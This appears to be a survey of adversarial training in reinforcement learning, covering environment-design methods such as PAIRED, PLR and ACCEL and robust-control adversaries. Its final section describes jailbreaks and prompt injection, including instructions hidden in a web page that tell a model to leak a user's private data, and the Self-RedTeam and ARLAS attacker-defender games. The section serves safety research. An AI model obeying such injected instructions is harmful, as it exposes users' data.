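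Laux and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the adversary cannot leave it in a position it can't recover from. This is reasonable for a robot arm that can reverse its movements, but it fails if the adversary can also build walls, because they could cut the agent off from some states.

### A maze with no way out

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary choose the task. This adversary, the *level builder*, starts with an empty 13-by-13 grid, then places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. Each finished maze is a *level*. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch of the grid and has 250 steps to reach the goal. It earns 1 − 0.9 × M/250 if it reaches the goal on step M, and 0 if it fails.

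In a zero-sum game, the builder's best strategy is to wall off the goal. The protagonist then earns 0 whatever it does, so a policy-gradient method has no better actions to reinforce and the protagonist learns nothing. The max–min problem doesn't distinguish between policies either, because they all have the same worst case.

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the builder for the protagonist's *regret*, which is the gap between the best return that any policy could earn on a level and the return that the protagonist earns there. For a policy π on level θ,

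Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return. Suppose the builder can choose from three levels. The goal is 25 steps away in an open room, and the protagonist takes 50 steps to find it. In a winding maze, the shortest route is 100 steps, and the protagonist finds it in one attempt out of eight. In the third level, walls surround the goal.

| Level | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Zero-sum builder's reward | Regret |
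|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| Winding maze | 0.64 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum builder picks the walled-off goal, while a builder that maximizes regret picks the winding maze, where the protagonist has the most to learn. Once the protagonist solves that maze reliably, its regret there falls and the builder has to find another level.

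Among levels that the protagonist can't solve, regret is also higher on the easier ones. If the protagonist always fails two mazes, its regret is 0.82 on the one with a 50-step route and 0.64 on the one with a 100-step route. The builder therefore starts with the shorter maze, and the levels get harder as the protagonist improves.

### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly built maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the *antagonist*. Their method, *protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design* (PAIRED), repeats four steps:

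1. The builder makes a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times, separately.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the builder and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If a level has no path to the goal, both agents earn 0, and so does the builder. The builder is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist can solve at least once and the protagonist doesn't solve reliably.

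The guarantee comes from treating the builder and the antagonist as one player. Together they choose a level and a policy for it, and their payoff is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If their choice is a best response to the protagonist, this difference is the protagonist's true regret on its worst level. The game between the pair and the protagonist is zero-sum, so at an equilibrium the protagonist has a *minimax-regret* policy, which is one with the lowest possible worst-case regret.

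The builder and the antagonist have to be a best response jointly, not just individually. If both agents always stand still and the builder always walls off the goal, none of the three can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium even though nobody has learned anything. Dennis and colleagues prove that at any equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, but this guarantees little if the antagonist is bad at the task.

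They also prove that a minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level under two conditions. A single policy must be able to solve them all, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns among successes or among failures. The ordinary worst-case rule lacks this property. Suppose policy A always earns 0, while policy B earns 100 on one level and −1 on another, which no policy can solve. The worst-case rule selects A, which never succeeds. Minimizing regret selects B, because its maximum regret is 1 and A's is 100.

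The mazes don't meet the second condition. The reward for solving a maze ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the lowest reward for success is only 0.1 above the reward for failure. A policy could therefore minimize its worst-case regret and still fail some long mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. They compared PAIRED with a zero-sum builder and with domain randomization, which placed the agent, goal and blocks at random.

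| Training | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-sum builder | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

All three methods did well on easy levels with scattered blocks, although the zero-sum builder's protagonists did worse with 50 blocks. PAIRED's builder learned to make corridors, which randomly placed blocks rarely form. PAIRED clearly helped, but its protagonists still failed most attempts on the two hardest tests.

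### Why the builder learns slowly

A builder that earns nothing for impossible levels may still make them, especially at the start of training. Dennis and colleagues also tried a builder that went through the grid square by square, choosing what to put in each. The mazes that its protagonist could solve had shortest routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual builder. They suspect that the untrained builder made mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the builder couldn't use the estimated regret to improve.

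*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes further difficulties. The builder gets a single reward after making dozens of choices, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. The builder's problem is also non-stationary, because both agents are changing. In practice, builders often settle on a narrow set of designs.

PAIRED failed badly in a car-racing simulation. The builder found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and after five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive round them. The builder had no incentive to make harder tracks, since these already produced a large gap between the two agents.

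Mediratta and colleagues modified PAIRED by rewarding the builder for varying its designs and training the protagonist partly to imitate the antagonist. They report that their improved versions did better than a leading replay method in car racing and about as well as the best editing method in mazes.

### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) needs no trained builder. It generates levels at random, estimates the protagonist's regret on each and stores the levels with the highest estimates for further practice. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) changed PLR so that the protagonist still tries each new random level, which lets the algorithm score it, but learns only from stored levels.

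Leaving new random levels out of training gives the protagonist less data to learn from, but it restores the minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a tenth of the training uses such levels, the protagonist's worst-case regret at equilibrium could be up to 0.2 above the minimum. Jiang and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In practice, the modified method, *robust PLR*, did better than the original on replicas of 20 Formula One tracks with half as many updates. Both versions of PLR also did better on test mazes within 250 million training steps than PAIRED did after three billion.

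Random search works less well in a large space of levels, where hard but solvable ones are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) introduces ACCEL, which starts from simple levels, such as empty rooms, and makes small random edits to stored levels with high regret. It keeps the edited levels on which estimated regret is also high. Protagonists trained with ACCEL solved 53% of mazes of 51 by 51 squares, which were far larger than any in training. Those trained with Robust PLR solved 25%, and the other methods failed.

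ACCEL relies on small edits to a level usually causing small changes in regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes levels where small edits can cause large changes. A locked door in a side wall makes no difference, but one that blocks the only route forces the agent to find a key first. Mead and colleagues therefore return to a trained builder, which creates each part of the level only when the protagonist sees it. The algorithm can then reward the builder for each part separately instead of once at the end. They report that this matches or beats replay methods in small environments and does much better in large ones.

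*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses robust PLR and ACCEL to address a different fault, in which an agent learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in most training levels. Levels where the two goals require different behavior may be rare, but an agent with the wrong goal has high regret on them, so a regret-maximizing adversary should select them often.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

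PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the protagonist's own attempts. *Positive value loss* averages how much the protagonist outperforms its critic's predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the protagonist has earned on the level so far.

Neither estimate works well on a level that the protagonist has never solved. If the protagonist has always failed the winding maze, its highest return is 0 and its critic will soon predict about 0. Both scores are then close to 0, although the protagonist's regret on the maze is 0.64. In effect, the estimates favour levels that the protagonist already solves often.

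Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, blame such estimates for the disappointing results of regret-based training. In a simulated navigation task, they scored levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the protagonist's success rate. A level it solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09. This gave more robust policies than PLR or ACCEL. Scoring by failure rate, 1 − p, did equally well when every candidate level was solvable. Failure rate is then close to true regret, so this result supports their diagnosis. Without that restriction, scoring by failure rate did badly because it selected impossible levels, as a zero-sum builder does.

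*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a solvable level still scores 0 if the protagonist has never solved it, and instead trains a classifier to predict which levels are feasible. It also criticizes PAIRED's solution because training a good antagonist uses computing that could have gone into trying more levels.

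Mead and colleagues propose an estimate based on lost opportunities. Suppose the protagonist gets close to the goal, raising its critic's prediction to 0.6, but then turns away and runs out of time. Positive value loss ignores the drop from 0.6 to 0, but the new estimate counts it as evidence that a better policy would have earned more. An impossible level can also score highly if the critic is too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues give a score of 0 to any level the protagonist has never solved, which brings back the objection to learnability.

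### Regret that no training can remove

Even perfect estimates of regret can lead the builder to choose the wrong levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent earns 1 for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is flip a coin, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze. In ordinary mazes, the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal, so its regret never exceeds 0.9. The builder therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and a policy can fail every ordinary maze and still satisfy the minimax-regret guarantee.

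Their algorithm, ReMiDi, trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret for a set time, then stops changing its behaviour in situations that can arise in those levels. It then repeats the process on levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. In one test, the agent had to find the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide the answer and make the stakes ten times higher. When the answer was hidden, agents trained with robust PLR and ReMiDi both succeeded about once in 64 attempts. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly, while robust PLR's failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

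Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this problem and used exact regret. They acknowledge that it has seldom been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because the methods used there estimate regret poorly, and they expect it to matter more as estimates improve. Using learnability instead of regret doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that flips a coin in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes get the highest possible learnability score.

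## Why the training game can fail, and how strong the adversary should be

Training can fail when the adversary is too strong. An adversary that builds levels can wall off every goal, leaving the protagonist with nothing to learn, and one that pushes a robot too hard can overwhelm it in the same way. An overwhelmed protagonist does badly even in training and stops improving. Training can also fail when the adversary is manageable. The two players may cycle, each dropping old tactics to counter the other's latest ones, so that the protagonist loses to adversaries it used to beat. Or the protagonist may overfit to one adversary, doing well in training but badly against adversaries it hasn't trained with.

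### Circling the equilibrium

A very simple zero-sum game is enough to produce a cycle. The protagonist chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the protagonist's return is

f(x, y) = xy.

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the return alone. Suppose both learn by gradient steps of size 0.1. The protagonist raises xy by moving x in the direction of y, and the adversary lowers it by moving y in the direction opposite to x:

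x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x.

If they move at the same time, the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started. This happens even though every step improved a player's result against the opponent's current choice. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

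If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the protagonist's new x, the pair stops moving away from the equilibrium but never gets closer. It follows a closed loop around the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds. Larger updates don't help either. Suppose both numbers must lie between −1 and 1 and each player switches to its best response on every turn. If y is positive, the protagonist chooses x = 1. The adversary then chooses y = −1, the protagonist x = −1, the adversary y = 1, and the cycle repeats.

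RARL lies between these cases because each side makes several updates before the other moves. Taking turns doesn't guarantee progress, but a robot's return is a far more complicated function than xy, so its training need not cycle. Alternating training of KataGo, for example, did not cycle.

### When the adversary can topple the starting controller

Zhang, Hu and Başar found in 2020 that RARL can be unstable even in simple linear-quadratic games, a result cited in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023). The game in which an adversary pushes a cart away from a line is one of these, because the cart's state changes linearly and the penalties are quadratic. When γ², the penalty weight on a push, is 3, the controller's gain at equilibrium is 0.82.

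A little arithmetic on the cart shows how training can miss this equilibrium. Suppose the designer first trains the controller without an adversary, which gives it a gain of 0.618, and then lets the adversary learn. A constant push of size w holds the cart at a distance of 1.618w, where the correction exactly cancels the push. Each step adds

(1.618w)² + w² − 3w² ≈ 0.62w²

to the total, so the adversary gains without limit by pushing for longer and harder. It has no best response to learn, and the controller faces ever larger pushes.

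The same happens with any gain below about 0.71. Above about 1.13, the adversary can cause it by pushing left and right in turn. The starting controller's gain must therefore lie between these limits, a narrower range than the 0 to 2 that steadies an undisturbed cart.

Training can fail even from a safe starting point if the players make large updates. Suppose the controller starts with a gain of 0.90 and the two sides take turns playing full best responses. The controller's gain moves to 0.75, 0.91, 0.74, 0.92, 0.72, 0.94 and finally 0.705, which is just outside the safe range. From there the adversary can raise the total without limit.

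A different order of updates avoids this. The adversary first finds its best response, the controller takes one small step to lower its total against that response, and the adversary then finds its best response again. Each step, if small enough, lowers the worst-case total, so the gain moves steadily to 0.82. The designer can also begin with a weaker adversary by raising the penalty from 3 to 4. The safe range then starts at about 0.58, so it includes the ordinary controller. Small steps from there lead to a gain of 0.76, which is a safe starting point for a penalty of 3.

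Nobody can calculate such limits for a walking robot, but a designer can take the same two precautions by starting from a policy that already withstands some disturbance and strengthening the adversary gradually.

### Several opponents, or one opponent's past

Overfitting needs a different remedy, because training may have converged against the adversary the protagonist knows. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, protagonists trained against several adversaries at once coped better with unfamiliar ones. A robot that is shoved from the left in one episode and from the right in the next can't do well just by leaning to one side. This protection requires adversaries that differ from each other, since five that behave the same way are no better than one.

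A single adversary can also supply variety if the protagonist trains against its past as well as its present behaviour. In the xy game, the players jump between the four corners, but the average of those corners is the equilibrium, (0, 0). *Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP) applies this idea to neural networks. Each player stores a sample of its own earlier actions and trains a second network to imitate their average. Its main network then learns a best response to the opponent's averaging network.

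*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) compared RARL with NFSP on a simulated car that had to keep to a lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximums. Both overfitting and overwhelming occurred in zero-sum training. Some protagonists became too cautious, and some failed early and never recovered. Others overfitted because the adversary nearly always used the largest disturbance allowed, which made it predictable.

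Ma and colleagues therefore tried a partly cooperative adversary. It received the negative of the protagonist's reward, plus a bonus of 3 for each of the two disturbances that stayed below the maximum. While the car drives poorly, weak and strong disturbances both make it fail, so the adversary does best with a weak one, which earns the bonus. As the car improves, weak disturbances no longer make it fail, and the adversary does better with a stronger one only if it lowers the car's reward by more than the lost bonus.

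This gave four combinations of algorithm and reward, which the researchers compared with a TRPO policy trained without disturbances. They drove each policy 500 times in each test. Only NFSP with the cooperative bonus did well in every test. It never left the road under random disturbances concentrated near the limit, or against an adversary trained to beat it. The TRPO policy also started safely in the adversary test, but its return fell quickly as the adversary improved.

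The other tests changed the car. In one, the steering could turn by at most 4.5 degrees per time step, to approximate a real test vehicle. In the other, the distance between the axles varied. NFSP with the bonus was safer than the TRPO policy in both and earned only slightly less. Most of the other adversarially trained policies, including zero-sum NFSP and RARL with the bonus, were worse than the TRPO policy on both safety and efficiency, so neither NFSP nor the bonus was enough by itself.

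The four adversarial methods can be compared fairly because they used the same networks, disturbance limit and training settings. The comparison with TRPO is less fair. Ma and colleagues matched training time, but after a common starting point the TRPO policy learned from about 40 million samples, while each RARL protagonist learned from about 8 million, in batches a tenth of the size. This difference may account for some of RARL's poor results. They also appear to have trained only one policy of each kind, so chance may have affected the ranking.

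### A protagonist that anticipates the reply

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tries to stabilize training by making the protagonist anticipate the adversary's reply. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Huang and colleagues argue that this describes robust training better than simultaneous play does, because engineers choose a policy first and then expose it to an uncertain world. When the policies are neural networks, the order of moves can change the result.

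The xy game shows the difference. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the adversary answers any positive x with −1 and any negative x with 1. A leader that accounts for this response maximizes −|x|, so its gradient steps move toward 0 instead of around it.

An ordinary policy gradient estimates how the return would change if the protagonist's weights changed and the adversary's stayed the same. Huang and colleagues add a second term:

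total effect = direct effect + (change in the adversary's reply) × (effect of that change on the return).

Calculating how the reply would change requires a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 10,000 weights has 100 million such pairs, so without approximations the method takes a lot of computation for large networks. It is guaranteed to converge only to a local solution, and only under conditions that a deep network may not meet.

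They also changed the adversary's objective to stop it from overwhelming the protagonist. The adversary maximizes

α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (best possible return),

where a separately trained agent estimates the best possible return. With α = 1 this is the usual zero-sum adversary, and with α = 0.5 it maximizes regret, as PAIRED's level builder does.

In one test, a highway merge, the protagonist had to join the main lane from a ramp while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. A zero-sum adversary that made three updates for each of the protagonist's soon learned to block the lane. After about 20 iterations, the protagonist's return had fallen to its lowest possible level and stayed there, and the protagonist drove to the end of the ramp without merging. With α = 0.5 and the leader's update, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and move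 straight on to the far one. Across a range of aggressiveness settings, it did much better than the zero-sum protagonist, and better than one trained without an adversary.

That test changes the objective and the learning rule together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Huang and colleagues tested them separately on a simulated lunar lander, where the adversary delayed the protagonist's commands by up to ten time steps. They first kept α at 0.5 and changed only the learning rule. The leader's update gave steadier training and less varied results than taking turns at equal rates or giving the adversary three updates for each of the protagonist's. They then kept the leader's update and varied α. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 gave robust policies, 0 did not, and 0.6 and 1 made the protagonist too cautious. Both changes therefore seem to help, although each result comes from five training runs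 on a simple task.

### Adding randomness to the players

Training can also get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves. In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues proposed using *Langevin sampling*, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The noise lets a player escape such solutions and sample a range of policies before settling on one.

Reddi and colleagues put the randomness into the adversary's actions instead. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), starts with an adversary that pushes at random and gradually makes it choose better. If J(s, a) is the protagonist's expected return after the adversary takes action a in state s, the adversary picks that action with probability proportional to

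exp(−J(s, a) / α).

The number α is called the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 2 and another with a return of 4. The adversary chooses the more harmful push 73% of the time at a temperature of 2 and 98% of the time at 0.5. As α approaches 0, that share approaches 100%, and at very high temperatures the adversary chooses the two pushes about equally often.

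Game theorists call the solution for players who choose this way a *quantal response equilibrium*. It changes smoothly with the payoffs, whereas a best response can jump from one action to another when the payoffs change slightly, as it does in the xy game. QARL automatically lowers the temperature as far as it can without the protagonist's return dropping below a set threshold. The final adversary is almost fully rational, so in theory the protagonist ends up playing the same game as in RARL.

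Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each. They scored performance by freezing each protagonist and training a new adversary against it, and robustness by removing the adversary and varying properties such as mass and friction. The percentages show the change from soft actor-critic (SAC) trained without an adversary. SAC is a standard algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

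| Training method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Hand-set increase in adversary's strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic increase in adversary's force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Automatic increase in adversary's rationality (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Langevin sampling doubled RARL's gain in robustness but lowered its performance. Every method except QARL had a lower performance score than SAC, which trained without an adversary. Reddi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the strong forces in their tests, which made learning difficult. They chose those forces to stress the algorithms. That choice favors methods that introduce the adversary gently, and RARL might have done better with a smaller force.

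The last two rows are the closest comparison, because both methods use the same kind of automatic schedule. One gradually raises the limit on the adversary's force, while QARL gradually makes the adversary's choices more harmful. The large difference in their results suggests that gradual training alone doesn't explain QARL's success. One possible reason is that QARL's adversary already uses strong pushes when it starts out random, so the protagonist gets used to their size before it has to cope with well-aimed ones.

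Reddi and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it. The RARL robot learned a policy that didn't reach the goal. The QARL robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others, and could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. The robot trained with the gradually rising force limit sometimes did this too.

### What too much strength costs

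Even when training succeeds, an adversary that is too strong makes the protagonist *over-conservative*, meaning that the protagonist gives up reward to guard against disturbances it will never meet. For example, a robot that always takes tiny steps is hard to knock over, but it may be too slow to be useful.

The cart's controller also lost average performance by being cautious, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this tradeoff in systems like the cart that face both random noise and an adversary. With an adversarial budget of zero, the problem is simply to do well on average. If there is no random noise, it becomes H-infinity control. Between these extremes, the size of the budget determines how much average performance the designer gives up.

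In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) measured the trade-off on simulated robots by mixing the adversary's action into the protagonist's, as Tessler and colleagues had done. When the adversary had a 1% share of the action, returns in the training environment were about as high as without an adversary. A 20% share reduced them markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on most robots, policies trained with that share lost a smaller proportion of their return when the mass changed. Between these settings, returns generally fell as the share rose, though not steadily, so a designer would have to train many policies to find the best value.

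Their method, A2P, adjusts the share during training. It measures the distance between the two players' actions and compares it with a moving average. In their formula, the share rises when the actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart, although their explanation describes the reverse. Distance is also a crude measure of harm, because a small change to a critical motor at a bad moment can topple a robot.

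Still, A2P did best on all four robots in their tests, which compared it with plain SAC and SAC with a fixed share across 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot. Its return during training stayed close to plain SAC's on most of the robots. It also beat a version that chose the share at random in each training epoch, so some of the benefit came from how it adjusted the share. All the comparisons used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of interference.

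### Leaving part of the reward within reach

A2P adjusts one setting for the whole task, but a push that a robot can easily survive on open ground may be fatal on a narrow bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that the limit should depend on the state. If the agent must cross the bridge, attacks have to be weak enough to leave it a chance of getting across. If a safe detour exists, strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take it.

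They define the limit by how much reward remains achievable. For each state and action, let Q be the best possible return without an attack and Q_worst the best possible return under the worst attack. An attack is *reward-preserving* at level α if a policy that adapts to it can still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst).

If Q is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, an attack must leave at least 68 achievable. Setting α to 0 allows the worst attack, and setting it to 1 allows only attacks that a well-adapted policy can fully overcome.

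The choice of α also affects which route is best. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 without attacks and 0 under the worst one, while the detour is worth 8 and 5 in the same two cases. If the attacks reduce the agent's value to the limit, α = 0.6 makes the bridge worth 6 and the detour 6.8, so the agent should take the detour. With α = 0.8 the values are 8 and 7.4, so the bridge is better. In a small grid world with strong attacks, the usual worst-case policy avoided the path to the goal altogether, whereas a policy computed with α = 0.3 reached the goal and still took some account of the danger.

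Nobody knows the best possible returns on a simulated robot, so Schott and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a copy of the protagonist that lags slightly behind it. They train a critic to predict this copy's return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the algorithm uses the critic to find the largest attack that preserves the required share, then draws the actual size at random around that limit. The estimate depends on the protagonist's own skill, so an attack may seem too strong to withstand only because the protagonist hasn't yet learned the right response. PLR's estimates of regret have a similar weakness.

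Their experiment attacked HalfCheetah policies with false observations. They took one trained SAC policy and continued its training against attacks of a constant, random or adaptive size. Policies trained with a constant size were robust mainly to attacks of about that size, while training with random sizes protected against a wider range. The adaptive policy with α = 0.6 got more reward than the others at every attack size and without any attack.

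All three methods started from the same policy and chose the attack's direction in the same way, so this is a fair test of how to choose the attack's size. But it covers one robot with three seeds per setting, and the researchers picked the best α using the same results they reported. The test attacks also followed a formula, and an adversary trained against the finished policies might have found weaknesses they missed.

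### Charging for the size of the push

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, go back to the ratio of error to disturbance in H-infinity control. A designer who charges the adversary for each push, as Morimoto and Doya did, has to choose the price. Lee and Lee instead make the adversary maximize

(accumulated cost to the protagonist) / (accumulated squared size of the pushes).

If the adversary pushes 10% harder, the denominator rises by 21%, so the adversary gains from the extra force only if the protagonist's cost rises by more than 21%. The method, called CoDRA, still caps the force, but the adversary's objective no longer favors using the maximum all the time.

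As defined, the ratio grows without limit as the pushes shrink to zero, because a pendulum that starts slightly off balance has some cost even if nothing pushes it. Lee and Lee add 1 to the quantities they divide by when they update the networks, which probably limits the problem. They also point out that the ratio doesn't provide the guarantee of H-infinity control, because it describes one particular adversary and not the worst possible one.

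They trained each method with 20 seeds on two simulated carts, one balancing a single pole and the other a pole hinged on top of another. They then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. These were the costs for the double pole, where lower is better:

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
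| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of CoDRA's episodes and in at least 54% of episodes for every other method in the main comparison, which did not include training with random pushes. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of the poles' masses, but its average lead over training with random pushes across all nine was small enough to be due to chance. On the single pole, CoDRA had no clear advantage. Its cost without a disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and RARL also did better under the largest force.

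Lee and Lee think the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage. A fall ends the episode with a penalty in the double-pole task, but not in the single-pole task. Their explanation fits the results, but the two tasks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

The comparison with RARL is closer than most because both adversaries pushed the same pole with the same maximum force, and the networks and number of training steps were also the same. But RARL's players took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, while CoDRA's learned at the same time, so the ratio may not explain all of the difference in results. The methods that altered the motor commands used a different kind of adversary, so their scores are weaker evidence about how strong an adversary should be.

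### Sparing a robot that is about to fall

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* takes the protagonist's present danger into account. In its example of a two-legged runner, an ordinary RARL adversary kept the robot low, tilted and nearly motionless for much of its training. The robot learned little there about running well. The proposed method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

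−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures the risk in state s. The risk rises when, for instance, the torso drops below a chosen height.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step when running well, 0.5 when wobbling and 0 when it has fallen. A zero-sum adversary gets the negative of this reward, so it does best by making the robot fall. If we also subtract a risk of 1 from the adversary's reward when the robot falls, the adversary gets −1 for a fallen robot, −1 for a steady one and −0.5 for a wobbling one. It now does best by keeping the robot wobbling, which lets the robot practise recovering. If the risk of a fall were only 0.2, the adversary would still do best by knocking the robot down, so the method depends on how heavily the risk is weighted. RACER adjusts this weighting during training.

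The second part of RACER deals with the critics. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower estimate, which prevents it from being too optimistic. Under attack, the two can disagree widely about the same action. If the true value is 100 and the critics estimate 80 and 120, SAC uses 80, and repeated underestimates of this kind can mislead the protagonist. RACER adds a penalty proportional to

(difference between the estimates)² / (4 × their average size).

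Here the penalty is 40² / 400 = 4. If the estimates were 95 and 105, it would be only 0.25, so the critics can still differ a little.

One experiment on the runner tests in isolation whether an adversary should ease its attacks when the robot is in danger. It compares an adversary that weakens its attacks in risky states with one that strengthens them and one that ignores the risk. Over five seeds, weakening attacks in these states gave the protagonist a much higher and less variable return, while strengthening them badly disrupted its training.

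The Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded even though its adversary earned extra reward for unbalancing it. This may be because the robot could already walk before it met the adversary, and because the adversary lost some reward for each attack. A protagonist that has learned to recover can benefit from attacks that would only keep a beginner on the ground. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same robot with each kind of adversary, both before and after it has learned to walk.

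## Language models trained against a learned attacker

Researchers also train language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this way. The protagonist, called the *defender* in this research, should refuse dangerous requests and help with ordinary ones. The adversary, or *attacker*, is a language model that writes text meant to make the defender fail. In most of these games, a third model, the *judge*, decides which one won.

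A user may disguise a dangerous request to get past a model's safety training, which is called a *jailbreak*. The attack can also come from a third party who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, for example telling it to send out the user's private data. This second kind of attack is called a *prompt injection*.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a jailbreak game called Self-RedTeam. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt injection game called ARLAS.

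| | Self-RedTeam | ARLAS |
|---|---|---|
| State | A seed request, harmful or benign | The user's task and the current web page |
| Attacker's action | A rewritten request | Text added to the page |
| Defender's action | A reply | A tool call, such as clicking a button |
| Reward | A judge's labels | Whether private data leaked and the task succeeded |
| Budget | The rewrite should keep the seed's intent | One insertion per step, at a random line |

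In Self-RedTeam, each side moves once. The defender sees the attacker's rewritten request but not the seed request, so it has to infer whether the intent is harmful. An ARLAS game lasts many steps and ends when the agent leaks data, completes the task, fails or runs out of time. The text the attacker adds changes the agent's observations, as a false sensor reading does. But real attackers can write such text too, so low exploitability matters here for its own sake, as it does against a rule-bound opponent.

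ARLAS gives the attacker 1 for a leak and −1 otherwise. The agent gets 1 for completing the task and −1 for a leak or a failure. Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but both players get −1 when the task fails without a leak. The penalty for failure stops the agent from avoiding leaks by doing nothing. But a leak is penalized no more than an ordinary failure, so an agent that is going to fail anyway has no incentive to protect the data.

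### Limiting changes to text

Text has no natural measure of distance comparable to the force of a push or the size of a pixel change. Changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning intact. Designers therefore limit changes in meaning. Self-RedTeam's attacker earns extra reward if the judge puts its rewrite in the same class, harmful or benign, as the seed. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), is stricter, because a rewrite that abandons the seed's intent always loses to one that keeps it.

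Both games also charge the players for drifting away from the models they started as. Let ρ(x) be the probability that AdvGame's attacker now gives to a text x, and ρ₀(x) the probability before training. If R is the reward, the attacker maximizes the average of

R − 0.1 × log(ρ(x) / ρ₀(x)).

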